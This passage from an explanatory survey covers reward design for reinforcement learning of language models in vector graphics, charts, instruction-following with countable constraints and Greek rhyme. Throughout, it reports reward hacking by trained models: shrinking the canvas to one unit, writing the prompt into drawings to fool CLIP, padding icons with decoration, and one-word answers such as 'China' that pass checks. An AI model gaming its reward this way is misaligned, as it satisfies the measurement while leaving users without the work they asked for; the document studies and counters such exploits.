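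The paper recommends equal weights as the default, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks. Under the syntax-heavy formula, the Llama model trained on that formula scores 0.684 on valid diagrams, while the one trained with the second equal-weight program would score 0.861. The syntax-heavy training therefore failed to maximise its own reward, which may reflect the run more than the weights. Each version had only one run, and runs vary a lot. The two equal-weight programs use identical formulas, yet they gave Llama syntactic scores of 0.869 and 0.926. When training started without the example diagrams, they gave 0.839 and 0.664, with 39 and 88 valid outputs. From that starting point, emphasising semantics beat the second equal-weight program on all three of Llama's scores and on validity.

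Removing the penalty had little effect on Llama, but Qwen began to use one small template for almost every description, so its syntactic scores barely varied (standard deviation 0.002). The template met about 12 of the 16 syntactic rules, and its simplicity explains the high pragmatic score. Training had settled on a mediocre solution, since the three scores average 0.754, compared with 0.793 for the second equal-weight run.

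Rombach and colleagues think the penalty preserves variety because different procedures need different structures to be valid. Their counts are hard to reconcile with this, since the template model produced 104 valid diagrams out of 105, more than the model trained with the penalty. Normalisation may offer another explanation. If three valid diagrams earn 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, and a fourth is invalid, the invalid one gets an advantage of about −1.7 whether $p$ is 0 or −1. But the gap in advantage between the best and worst valid diagrams shrinks from 0.31 when $p=0$ to 0.13 when $p=-1$. The penalty may therefore have slowed Qwen's move towards the simplest diagrams by reducing the effect of small differences in quality.

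## Vector graphics scored by rendering them

Many logos, icons and charts on the web use Scalable Vector Graphics (SVG), a text format that describes a picture as a list of drawing instructions. One line might give a circle's centre and radius, and another the points of a curve. A browser renders the file, which means it turns the instructions into pixels. Very different files can produce the same picture. Each of these lines draws a square with sides of 80 units:

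`<rect x="10" y="10" width="80" height="80"/>`

`<path d="M10 10h80v80h-80z"/>`

The same rectangle can be written in vector code as a polygon or as a single very thick line. Supervised training compares the model's code with one stored file, token by token, so it penalises one version when the stored file contains the other. It also counts a wrong digit as one wrong token, whether the digit moves a shape slightly or moves it off the page. Rendering the code and scoring the picture avoids both problems. In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on such scores, a method they called reinforcement learning from rendering feedback (RLRF).

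### Copying a picture

RLRF's main task is copying. The model receives a picture and writes SVG code to reproduce it, so the scoring program has a target. The reward is a weighted sum of scores for pixels, appearance and code length, each between −1 and 1. The pixel score is

$$R_{\text{img}}=\text{clip}\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\lVert \hat I_{\text{target}}-\hat I_{\text{copy}}\rVert^2,\ -1,\ 1\right)$$

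where $N$ is the number of pixel values, and the hats mean that the program has rescaled each picture to mean zero and variance one. After that rescaling, the average squared difference equals $2(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two pictures, so the score is $2\rho-1$ with a floor of −1. A perfect copy scores 1 and an unrelated picture about −1. A washed-out copy with all its contrast halved also scores 1, because the team wanted the score to ignore exposure. A second version compares only the edges in the two pictures.

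The appearance score uses DreamSim, a learned measure built on three frozen image-recognition networks:

$$R_{\text{sim}}=1-2d$$

The paper calls $d$ a similarity, but the formula only works if $d$ is a distance, since otherwise identical pictures would get the lowest reward. The length score compares the number of tokens in the model's code, $L$, with the number in the reference file, $L^*$:

$$R_{\text{len}}=1-\left(\frac{\max(0,\ L-L^*/2)}{L^*}\right)^2$$

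Rodriguez and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba that reads images, on 1.7 million pictures with their SVG files. They then ran GRPO for 500 steps on about 16,000 pictures, with 64 attempts at each. Their version of GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the 64 attempts from each attempt's reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a tiny difference in reward causes only a tiny update.

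| Complex test pictures | Pixel error | Structural similarity | DINO similarity | Length against reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, original | 23.10 | 61.4 | 78.0 | 765 tokens shorter |
| After supervised training | 8.60 | 79.4 | 93.0 | 2,800 longer |
| After RLRF | 4.01 | 89.2 | 96.3 | 248 longer |
| VTracer, a tracing program | 4.25 | 87.9 | 95.8 | 12,900 longer |
| LIVE, which optimises each picture separately | 2.22 | 88.1 | 93.5 | 18,300 longer |

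Reinforcement learning halved the pixel error and removed most of the surplus code. Older methods can match or beat the model's accuracy, but their files run to many thousands of tokens and are hard to edit. For these results, the model drew five candidates and a program kept the one with the lowest pixel error. A user could do the same in this task because they already have the target image.

The choice of score made surprisingly little difference. The team tried seven combinations on a smaller model, including DreamSim alone and pixels alone, and all of them reached a pixel error between 4.50 and 4.90. Quite different measures of similarity give similar results when the program has the right picture to compare with. The team also dropped the KL penalty without trouble. Removing it from AeSlides had produced repetitive templates, but here the model has to copy one specific picture, so there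 is less variety to lose.

The gains were less consistent on unfamiliar material. Rodriguez and colleagues tested two model sizes on collections of emoji, font characters and icons that were not in the training data. They write that every measure improved on the emoji, but their reported scores for structural similarity, which the reward did not include, fell on all three collections for both models. For the larger model on emoji, the score fell from 81.9 to 73.9. DINO similarity rose in every case, but it is computed with a network related to one of those in DreamSim, so training had partly optimized for it.

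### Tiny canvases and shrinking code

An SVG file declares the size of its own canvas. The first version of the scoring program rendered each drawing at its declared size and shrank the target to match. The model learned to declare a canvas of one unit by one unit, which reduced both pictures to almost nothing and made them easy to match. Rodriguez and colleagues fixed this by always rendering at the target's size.

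The model also wrote shorter and shorter code until its output became unusable. The team attributes this to the length score continuing to rise as code shrank below half the reference length. Under the published formula, the score stops rising at that point but never falls, so it doesn't discourage further shortening. One fix the team tried was to give a score of −1 to anything under half the reference length. They found it more stable to give length a weight of only 0.1 early in training and raise the weight gradually.

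A gentler formula might have avoided the problem. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *RefineSVG*, also trained models to copy pictures, but their length score doesn't reward a model for making its code shorter than the reference:

| Code length as a multiple of the reference | RLRF length score | RefineSVG length score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
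| 2 | −1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 |

Code length in *RefineSVG* fell quickly and then levelled off, while the drawings improved. The average file was 8,910 tokens long after supervised training and later shrank to 634. The two projects differ in too many other ways to credit the formula alone.

### Drawing from a description

A request for "a purple clipboard with yellow accents" comes with no target picture. Comparing each drawing with one stored clipboard would mark down good alternatives, as comparison with reference posters did in PosterCopilot. So developers use networks that estimate how well a picture fits a caption. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web. It converts the caption and the picture into two lists of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them.

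When Rodriguez and colleagues used the CLIP score as a reward, the model wrote the prompt as text inside the picture, because CLIP gives a high score to a picture of the right words. The team responded by deleting text elements before rendering and adding a judge model to the reward. Deleting text also removes words that a drawing needs, such as the word on a stop sign. They also found CLIP a weak guide for drawings made of simple shapes, which look little like the photographs it was trained on. They replaced it with a judge model that gives a yes or no answer on whether the drawing resembles the description.

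On captions of everyday photographs, this training raised the accuracy rating of Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, from 2.74 to 3.65 out of 5. The ratings came from a larger judge in the same family as the one used in training, and the paper reports no human comparison of drawings made before and after it.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, had more success with caption matching. Their reward, when there is no reference picture, is

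$$R=g\cdot\tfrac12(1+\cos\theta)$$

where $g$ is a validity gate that checks the response's structure and whether its code renders, and $\theta$ is the angle between the caption and the picture according to SigLIP, a newer network of the same type. They removed text-centred items from the training data to discourage the written-prompt trick. A model then answered questions about the drawings, and its share of correct answers rose from 0.325 before training to 0.596. With a large version of CLIP as the scorer, it still reached 0.571.

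This conflicts with the finding that CLIP gives a poor training signal, though differences in the starting models may explain it. Chen and colleagues began with a model that scored only 8.8 out of 100 for putting the right objects, colours and positions together. A rough score can probably distinguish a recognisable motorcycle from a heap of shapes, but it may be of little use once most drawings are recognisable.

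### Rewarding three learned scores at once

In *RULER*, Ran, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested using only learned scores as the reward. They trained Qwen3-8B on a weighted sum of CLIP, aesthetic and preference scores. The last two come from networks that predict how attractive people would find a picture and which pictures they would prefer. They trained other versions with rubrics, using the same method. GPT-5-mini evaluated all the drawings against one general rubric. Each cell gives the result for illustrations, then for icons.

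| Reward | Text match (CLIP) | Aesthetic score | General rubric score | Tokens per drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.244, 0.266 | 4.309, 4.424 | 0.432, 0.395 | 400, 300 |
| CLIP, aesthetic and preference | 0.196, 0.232 | 6.697, 6.210 | 0.464, 0.262 | 700, 6,300 |
| One rubric for all prompts | 0.244, 0.266 | 4.813, 4.793 | 0.660, 0.591 | 700, 300 |
| A rubric for each prompt | 0.249, 0.269 | 4.859, 4.873 | 0.693, 0.683 | 2,000, 700 |

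Training on the three scores raised the aesthetic score far above that of any other version. Text match fell in both collections even though it was part of the reward. A likely reason is that the aesthetic score dominated the sum, since it moved by about two points and CLIP by only a few hundredths. The team did not try normalising each score separately, as AeSlides did, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the scores themselves from the effect of how they were added.

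The damage was worst on icons. The model covered them with dense overlapping strokes and repeated decorative lines, which made the code about twenty times longer and lowered the rubric score below its starting point. The reward hacking was milder on illustrations. Their rubric score rose slightly, from 0.432 to 0.464, but text match fell by a fifth.

### Repeatable scores and verified properties

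Chen and colleagues describe their reward as verifiable, but only one of its two parts, the rendering check, verifies anything. If the renderer produces a picture without an error, the file works in that renderer, even if the drawing is strange. The SigLIP score is just as repeatable, but getting the same score again adds no evidence that the drawing shows a motorcycle.

Pixel distance is closer to the rendering check because it measures a defined difference between any two pictures. After Rodriguez and colleagues fixed the canvas size, pixel distance again measured what they intended. The aesthetic network could not be repaired so simply, and Ran and colleagues used rubrics instead.

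Testing the aesthetic score against human ratings before training would not have ruled it out. Ran and colleagues had ten annotators rate 900 drawings from three models that had not been trained on any of these rewards. The aesthetic score had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the ratings, compared with 0.55 for CLIP. These correlations are respectable, but they were measured on ordinary drawings. The icons with thousands of tokens of decoration appeared only after a model had begun to exploit the score during training.

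### A rubric for each prompt

The general rubric score did better in the same test, with a correlation of 0.79. Some of that agreement is expected, because the annotators were told to consider prompt fidelity, composition, rendering and style, which the rubric also covers. But the result gave Ran and colleagues a reason to use rubrics as rewards, and they went further by writing a new rubric for each prompt.

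Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, first draws one good answer to the prompt, then writes six criteria for judging other answers:

1. whether the concept is recognisable without text
2. whether the main parts and distinctive details are present
3. the quality of the outline and shapes
4. the composition
5. the finish of the rendering
6. the consistency and interest of the style

For a lighthouse at dusk, the second item might ask for a lamp, a tower and an evening sky. The team told Claude not to require particular positions, colours or numbers of parts unless the prompt does, so that the rubric doesn't simply describe the one example. They also had a judge score each example drawing against its own rubric, and discarded rubrics on which the drawing scored below 0.9. Writing the rubrics for the 30,737 training prompts cost about $2,000.

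During training, a smaller frozen judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, gives each of the six items a score between 0 and 1. The reward is the weighted average, with a weight of 4 for composition and 5 for everything else. Ran and colleagues say this creates "explicitly verifiable sub-goals". The items are more specific than a single score for beauty, but the scores are still a learned judge's estimates of qualities such as whether an outline looks refined.

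Training on prompt-specific rubrics beat training on the general one by 0.033 on illustrations and 0.092 on icons, even though the evaluation used the general rubric, with a different judge than in training. Each training run appears to have been done only once. The repeated tests varied only the random sampling of drawings from a finished model, so they don't measure how much a second training run would differ.

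Small changes to the rubric could also bring back old exploits. One stricter version put more emphasis on structure, dropped the style items and subtracted points for readable text. The model still wrote the prompt into its drawings, evidently because the penalty didn't outweigh the reward for doing so. Its score on illustrations fell to 0.536, lower than when the team removed any one of the three pairs of items from the normal rubric.

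### What people preferred

Ran and colleagues also asked three people to compare finished drawings for 150 prompts. The judges saw each prompt with two drawings in random order, without the models' names or any rubric scores.

| RULER compared with | RULER preferred | Tie | Other preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 122 | 14 | 14 |
| Qwen3-32B, a larger untrained model | 84 | 23 | 43 |
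| VectorFusion | 73 | 13 | 64 |

The first row is good evidence, independent of the rubric, that training improved the drawings. The trained model won some comparisons automatically, because the untrained model's code failed to render about 5% of icons and 11% of illustrations, and a failure counted as a loss. Without those wins, the trained model would still have a large lead.

Comparing RULER with VectorFusion, which takes about 72 minutes to optimise each drawing, is a harder test of the score. RULER scores well above VectorFusion on the general rubric, by 0.082 on illustrations and 0.173 on icons, but the human judgments split 73 to 64, which could easily be chance. The rubric may be better for measuring improvement within one model than for comparing drawings made in very different ways. Only one person judged each pair, so the study doesn't measure how often judges would disagree.

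No people compared RULER with the versions trained on the general rubric or on the three learned scores. People have therefore confirmed that this reward produced better drawings than no reinforcement learning, but the evidence that writing a separate rubric for each prompt works better comes only from a judge model.

### Charts need exact geometry

A copy of a chart can be marked right or wrong more clearly than a drawing of a lighthouse can. If a bar 200 pixels tall represents sales of 50 and the copy makes it 220 pixels tall, the bar now represents sales of 55. The chart still looks much the same, so a network that compares overall appearance may barely lower the copy's score. In an illustration, making a tree 10% taller would usually do no harm.

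The reward designs reflect this difference. *RefineSVG*, which copies general pictures, gives half its weight to learned DINOv2 similarity and only 0.3 to pixel error, on the grounds that pixel error is too sensitive to small shifts that people don't notice. Cui, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Chart2SVG*, took the opposite view for charts and left learned similarity out. Their visual reward is

$$R_{\text{vis}}=\tfrac13\left(\text{IoU}_{\text{fg}}+\text{SSIM}+\text{PSNR}\right)$$

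The first term is the intersection over union of the two charts' non-background areas. SSIM compares local structure, including thin lines and lettering, and PSNR measures pixel accuracy. A separate code score rewards files that render and penalises needless length.

On real-world charts from outside the training collection, reinforcement learning with this reward raised PSNR from 6.8 to 14.0 and SSIM from 0.467 to 0.695 for the smaller of two models. Foreground overlap fell from 0.377 to 0.264, even though it was part of the reward. This fall is less alarming than the fall in text match on illustrations, because a model can get a moderate overlap score by covering the right area with the wrong shapes. For example, if a chart's marks fill 40% of its area, a solid rectangle over the whole chart scores 0.4. The overlap term was still useful alongside the others, since removing it lowered overlap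 further, to 0.180, and raised the share of failed charts from 0.5% to 9.9%.

Geometric scores suit charts better, but they still don't check the data. Cui and colleagues extracted the data from the larger model's charts and found the right number of values in 67% of bar charts, 75% of pie charts and 65% of line charts. Among those charts, numerical accuracy was only 0.18, 0.13 and 0.22, respectively. No other model they tested did much better. One reason may be that pixel scores give little weight to small but important details. Changing an axis label from 10 to 100 alters only a few pixels but multiplies a bar's apparent value by ten. When the original figures are known, a program could compare the extracted values with them directly, but the reward included no such check.

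## Written answers with countable constraints

A writing request can include conditions that a program can check. For example, a user might ask for an explanation of the tides in under 200 words, with no commas and at least three uses of the word "moon". A few lines of code can check all three conditions, but they can't determine whether the text explains the tides.

### IFEval and IFBench

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the first widely used test of this kind. Each of its 541 prompts combines an ordinary request with one or more of 25 types of condition, such as a minimum number of sentences, a required closing phrase, or an answer entirely in capitals. GPT-4 met every condition on 76.9% of the prompts.

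Even checks this simple can give wrong results. If a model must end an email with a certain phrase and puts it in bold, the formatting marks cause an exact text match to fail. IFEval therefore also reports a looser score, which removes such marks, the first line, the last line, or some combination of these, and accepts the answer if any version passes. Zhou and colleagues warn that the looser score can pass answers that should fail, such as one that is too long until its first line is removed.

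By 2025, models with only two billion parameters were scoring above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained their models on IFEval's 25 constraint types, so they wrote 58 new ones for a test called IFBench. Most of its 300 prompts attach the new constraints to real users' requests. One constraint requires the response to contain exactly N numbers, another requires a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and another requires words whose lengths are all prime numbers. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then leading models, scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting, although many of the new constraints are also harder.

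### Training on the checks

The same programs can supply a training reward. Pyatkin and colleagues took requests from the Tulu 3 training data and added up to five or six conditions to each, using IFEval's 25 types and 29 new types written for training. They used a list of known conflicts to avoid combining contradictory conditions. They then ran GRPO with a reward that adds up the credit for each condition the answer meets and does not depend on the original request.

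None of IFBench's 58 constraint types appeared in training, so it tests whether the skill carries over to new constraints. AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to general requests, gives a rough measure of how training affected the model's other abilities. The starting model is a version of Tulu 3 8B already trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| | IFEval | IFBench | IFBench, word-level conditions | AlpacaEval 2 |
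|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 7.0 | 33.5 |
| Trained on the checks | 92.2 | 44.6 | 48.1 | 21.3 |
| Checks plus a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | not reported | 31.6 |

Variety in training helped the skill carry over. Models did best on both tests when they had trained with several conditions per prompt, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. For numeric conditions such as word limits, training on a wider range than the test's worked at least as well as training on the same range, while training on a range entirely outside the test's worked less well.

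Some of the gain on new conditions may come from the model learning to write very little, since a very short answer rarely repeats a word too often or breaks a pattern. The fall on AlpacaEval 2 is consistent with this, and so is one of the trained model's answers. When asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices, in at least 972 words and with certain keywords, the model printed the keywords in bold over and over and never mentioned flowers.

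To counter this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model trained on general preferences. If an answer earns some credit $V$ from the checks, its reward becomes $V+1$ when the reward model's score is above a fixed threshold and $V-0.5$ when it isn't. A compliant answer with $V=1$ therefore earns 2 if it is good and 0.5 if it is poor, while an answer that meets no condition earns nothing, however good it is. With this change, the AlpacaEval 2 score recovered almost completely, but IFBench kept only about a quarter of its gain (last row of the table). Pyatkin and colleagues call the loss slight, which is hard to accept for IFBench. The run with the reward model lasted only 1,100 steps, though, so more training might have recovered some of the difference.

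### Answers that shrink

Other teams have run into the same problem. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Pyatkin and colleagues' training set. The median answer length fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps. The reward had reached its maximum by then, but answers kept getting shorter, with a median of 18 words after 390 steps. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternative history of the 1911 revolution in China, with no word used more than four times. The model answered with the single word "China" and received the full score.

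In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) describe a model that met a formatting constraint without answering the question. They were building it for the Russian company T-Tech, where it now handles 116 million internal requests a month. One prompt asked how many people in a sample of 250 would have allergies if one in five people do, and required the answer to be an acrostic of the word "EXAMPLE". The model wrote only the seven letters, one per line.

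T-Tech's team kept the formula with $+1$ and $-0.5$ but replaced the fixed threshold, since the same reward-model score can be good for one prompt and poor for another. They set each prompt's threshold to the average score of eight answers from a much larger model. On a Russian version of IFEval, this did better than penalising short answers or having a judge model penalise poor ones. The team didn't compare it with a fixed threshold.

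Goldstein and colleagues instead included the subject matter in the conditions. Their prompts require a document with set sections. Besides rules about language or word counts, a prompt may require a section to discuss a specific topic, such as how an ice hockey championship began. A judge model checks these content requirements. With this reward, the median answer stayed between 389 and about 534 words, and no high-scoring answer had fewer than 30. But the model's IFBench score rose by only 0.8 points, compared with 16.0 for the model trained on the countable conditions.

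Checks don't always have this effect when they are only part of the reward. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) combined 23 countable types of condition with 25 that need judgement, such as imitating an author's style, and added mathematics and science problems. IFEval scores rose for all four models. Scores on a general writing test rose slightly for three of them and fell from 7.6 to 7.1 for the fourth, which had been the best at writing.

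### The trade-off in released models

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of the trade-off between constraint satisfaction and response quality. Constraint satisfaction is the share of prompts on which an answer met every condition, as checked by IFBench's programs. For response quality, judge models rated from 1 to 10 how well the answer handled the request, and their instructions left out the conditions.

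They first tested current frontier models, with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges. Each model whose answers they compared with and without the conditions scored well on the requests alone. Adding the conditions lowered quality, most of all for the models that satisfied the most conditions. For one request, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation that the judges rated 9.33 on average. When the same request also asked for exactly five numbers, the model's entire answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and its rating fell to 2.00. The checking program gave that answer full credit. Several developers and the evaluation company Artificial Analysis report only this kind of credit when they describe how well a model follows instructions.

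Frontier models differ in many ways, so this pattern alone can't show that training on checks caused the drop. The Allen Institute publishes versions of each OLMo 3 model from before and after reinforcement learning, which allows a closer comparison. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues tested, the later version satisfied more conditions but gave worse answers. But the reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so training on checks may not have caused the whole decline.

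In a controlled experiment, Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations on 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. Four used Qwen3 models with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, with or without written reasoning before the answer. The fifth used Tulu 3 8B. Training only on the constraint checks raised average constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 44.93% but lowered average quality from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality declined in all five configurations. Word-level constraints brought the largest gain in satisfaction and the largest loss of quality, and answers to those prompts became much shorter.

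### The term missing from the reward

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain what the checks leave out. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the conditions and $y$ the answer. The probability of an answer given both the request and the conditions is proportional to the product of two factors:

$$p(y\mid x,c)\;\propto\;p(c\mid x,y)\times p(y\mid x)$$

The full rule also divides by $p(c\mid x)$, but that is the same for every answer, so only the two factors affect which answer is best. The first, $p(c\mid x,y)$, is the probability that the answer meets the conditions. A program can check this, and the reward measures it. The second, $p(y\mid x)$, is how probable the answer would be if the user had made the request without conditions, which the reward does not measure.

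The five-number answer has a perfect first factor but a tiny second one, because hardly anyone would respond to an ordinary question with "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". A reward that included both factors would favour the most natural answer among those that pass the checks. Consistent with this account, the models' answers became much less probable given the request after training on the checks alone, and the later OLMo 3 versions changed in the same way.

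An obvious repair is to add the missing factor to the reward. A frozen copy of the starting model can estimate it by reading the request without the conditions and computing how probable it finds each token of the answer. Yoon and colleagues average the logarithms of these probabilities:

$$\ell(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

For example, a value of −1.5 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.22. Bayes' rule strictly calls for the sum of the logarithms, but the sum falls with every extra token, so it would reward short answers, which are already the problem. The average removes that advantage, but repetition raises it, because another copy of a sentence is highly predictable once a model has written it a few times.

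When the team added a bonus of $0.1\,e^{\ell}$ for answers that met at least one condition, the smallest model's answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of two-token sequences that were distinct fell from 0.713 to 0.177. Average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68, while quality fell to 1.91, lower than with the checks alone.

### CALIF

The team's solution, Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following (CALIF), stops treating higher likelihood as always better. Before training begins, the starting model answers each prompt twice, once with the conditions and once without. The frozen copy scores both answers against the request alone. The first score, $\ell_0$, becomes a floor, and the second, $\ell_1$, becomes a ceiling. If $v$ is the share of conditions that a new answer meets, its reward is

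$$R=\begin{cases}v & \text{if } \ell<\ell_0\\ v+0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1 \text{ and } v>0\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell>\ell_1\end{cases}$$

An answer within the band that meets no conditions also earns 0. An answer below the floor keeps its credit from the checks but gets no bonus, because it is less like a natural response than the model's answer before training. An answer above the ceiling loses all credit, because it is more predictable than the model's normal response to the request, which may be a sign of repetition.

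Suppose a prompt has two conditions, with $\ell_0=-1.5$ and $\ell_1=-0.8$. These numbers are invented, but the formulas come from Yoon and colleagues.

| Answer | Conditions met | $\ell$ | Checks alone | Checks plus likelihood | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 2 of 2 | −1.2 | 1 | 1.030 | 1.1 |
| Required words and nothing else | 2 of 2 | −5.0 | 1 | 1.001 | 1 |
| One sentence repeated many times | 2 of 2 | −0.6 | 1 | 1.055 | 0 |
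| Full answer that misses a condition | 1 of 2 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.537 | 0.6 |

The checks alone give the first three answers the same score, and adding the likelihood ranks the repetitive one first. CALIF ranks the full answer first, with a reward of 1.1, which is the share of conditions met (2/2) plus the bonus of 0.1.

If these four answers formed a GRPO group under CALIF, training would still reinforce the bare list of required words. Its advantage would be 0.75, compared with 0.98 for the full answer and −0.17 for the good answer that misses one condition. The bonus has more effect later in training, when most answers pass. In a group of two full answers and two bare lists, the rewards would be 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 1. Dividing by the small standard deviation would turn the 0.1 difference into advantages of +1 for the full answers and −1 for the bare lists.

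Across the five configurations, CALIF raised average constraint satisfaction to 34.64% and raised quality slightly, to 4.59. Its gain in constraint satisfaction was a little over two fifths of the gain from training on the checks alone, but some of that larger gain came from answers nobody would want. On prompts where a model failed before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points with the checks alone and 0.28 with CALIF.

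Tests on the smallest model show that the floor and the ceiling do separate jobs:

| Qwen3-1.7B | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Quality | Average $\ell$ | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checks alone | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without the floor | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the ceiling | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

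Without the floor, the bare answer gets the same bonus as the full one, and the results are close to those from the checks alone. Removing the ceiling makes answers longer and more predictable.

A stronger KL penalty seems a poor substitute for CALIF. When Yoon and colleagues trained on the checks alone with a penalty 50 times stronger, quality returned to 3.98, but constraint satisfaction reached only 23.00%, less than one percentage point above the starting model.

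The ceiling could reject good work because it comes from a single sampled answer. If that answer is unusual, a clear and predictable one may score zero. The team tried estimating both limits from eight samples each, with a slightly narrower band and a slightly wider one, and the averages barely changed. The stable averages support the overall result, but they don't measure how many good answers lost their reward.

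### How much depends on judge models

GPT-5.6 Sol scored the quality of answers from the five configurations in the experiments with CALIF, and no people rated any answers. In a direct comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol also rated CALIF's answers above those of the models trained on the checks, with a win rate of 78% when ties count as half. The two results are not independent, because the same model judged both. The criteria in its scoring instructions include depth and creativity, which may favour long answers.

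Judge models can be unreliable on this kind of material. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested how well they rank answers by how closely the answers follow instructions. Gemini 3 Pro's rankings correlated at 0.609 with the reference rankings, compared with 0.755 for people's. Goldstein and colleagues had people check 305 of their own judge's verdicts, and the judge had accepted 45 of the 78 answers that the people rejected. The judge's instructions also matter. When T-Tech's team asked a judge model which of two pieces of writing was better, its agreement with human raters was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.79 when they asked the model to mark each piece against a list of criteria before deciding.

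However, detecting the collapse under the checks alone doesn't require a subtle judge. The answers' length and likelihood both fell sharply, and a program can measure both. Readers can also see the collapse in the examples. One trained model, asked to explain what a piece of code does without using any word more than five times, replied "config". The judge gave it 1 out of 10, and few human readers would disagree.

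CALIF's benefits are harder to confirm this way. Length and likelihood stayed near their starting values, which at least rules out both kinds of collapse, but likelihood was part of the reward. The claim that quality held steady depends on GPT-5.6 Sol detecting smaller losses, such as a vaguer explanation or a missing fact. Three other instruction-following tests, which score answers against specific requirements, give some support. CALIF improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the checks alone did so in 14.

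The team also tried giving the 0.1 bonus for a judge's approval instead of for likelihood. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, quality was higher than with CALIF for both models tested (5.43 against 5.23, and 5.32 against 4.95), while constraint satisfaction was about two to three points lower. The training judge used the same instructions as the final evaluation, which probably helped the judge-based version. CALIF's clearest advantage is lower compute, because it needs no judge during training, only one extra pass over each answer by a model already in memory.

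### Conditions that rule out a good answer

Some of the lost quality may be unavoidable. One IFBench condition requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, and another forbids spaces. Nobody could write a clear summary of a news story under either rule. A training condition forbids repeating any word, so the tiramisu recipe that Pyatkin and colleagues use to illustrate it could include "the" only once.

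A few conditions rule out answering the request. One tells the model to repeat the request with its first word changed and not to answer it. Another tells it to output one given sentence and ignore everything else. Pyatkin and colleagues write that they checked the prompts by hand to avoid cases where a model could satisfy only the request or only the condition, but these conditions seem to create that conflict. The judge is given only the original request, so it will give an obedient response a very low score. This is a fault of the measurement, because the response does what the user asked.

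Such conditions can't account for most of the decline. Three of IFBench's 58 types require only copying, so they make up about 5% of the test if the prompts are spread evenly across the types. Even if the scores for all of those answers fell from 10 to 1, the average would drop by less than half a point, while the measured drop was 1.55.

There is also direct evidence that models could have met the conditions without losing quality. On prompts where a model met the conditions both before and after training, quality fell by an average of 1.26 points under the checks alone. In the code example, the untrained model explained the function in three sentences without breaking the limit on repeated words, and the judge gave it a 7. A full explanation can also include five figures, and even the acrostic has room to say that about 50 people would have allergies.

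It is less clear how good a compliant answer can be under the hardest conditions. A history chapter that uses no word more than four times would have to be short and awkward, though it could still be much better than the answer "China". None of these studies tested this by having skilled writers answer the same prompts.

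## Stories and other open-ended writing

A request for a story may set a word limit or a compulsory first line, and a program can check both. But a text can pass every check and still not be worth reading, as with the countable constraints in IFBench. CALIF addressed this by rewarding answers that stayed about as probable as the model's ordinary writing, but a good story may need to be better than that. Developers have therefore tried to score more of what readers value, using reference texts, reward models, judges and rubrics. Poetry is a useful starting point because some of its form follows rules.

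### Rhyme and metre

*LLMs Got Rhythm?* (Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina, 2026) describes a rhyme checker for Modern Greek. The program splits words into syllables, finds the stressed syllable from the written accent, and converts the spelling into sounds. It then compares the line endings from the stressed vowel onwards. The conversion matters because Greek has several spellings for the same vowel, so κρίνοι ("lilies") and κρίνει ("judges") sound identical.

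This is hard for language models, partly because their tokens often cut across syllables. The study tested three models, all since superseded, on requests for 26 short poems with specified kinds of rhyme. In a second run, the checker listed the faulty rhymes and the model tried again, up to 15 times.

| Model | Valid poems, no checker | Valid poems, with checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 3.8% | 73.1% |
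| GPT-4o | 0% | 42.3% |
| Claude 4.5 | 0% | 34.6% |

The first column makes the models look worse at rhyming than they are. When asked for a "pure" rhyme, Claude 3.7 offered σκληρό (*skliró*) and θησαυρό (*thisavró*), which also share the consonant before the stressed vowel. The checker classified this as a "rich" rhyme and rejected it, although most readers would hear a good rhyme.

The checker was used to guide revision, not as a training reward, though it could serve as one. It tests only rhyme, so a poem that passes may still be nonsense.

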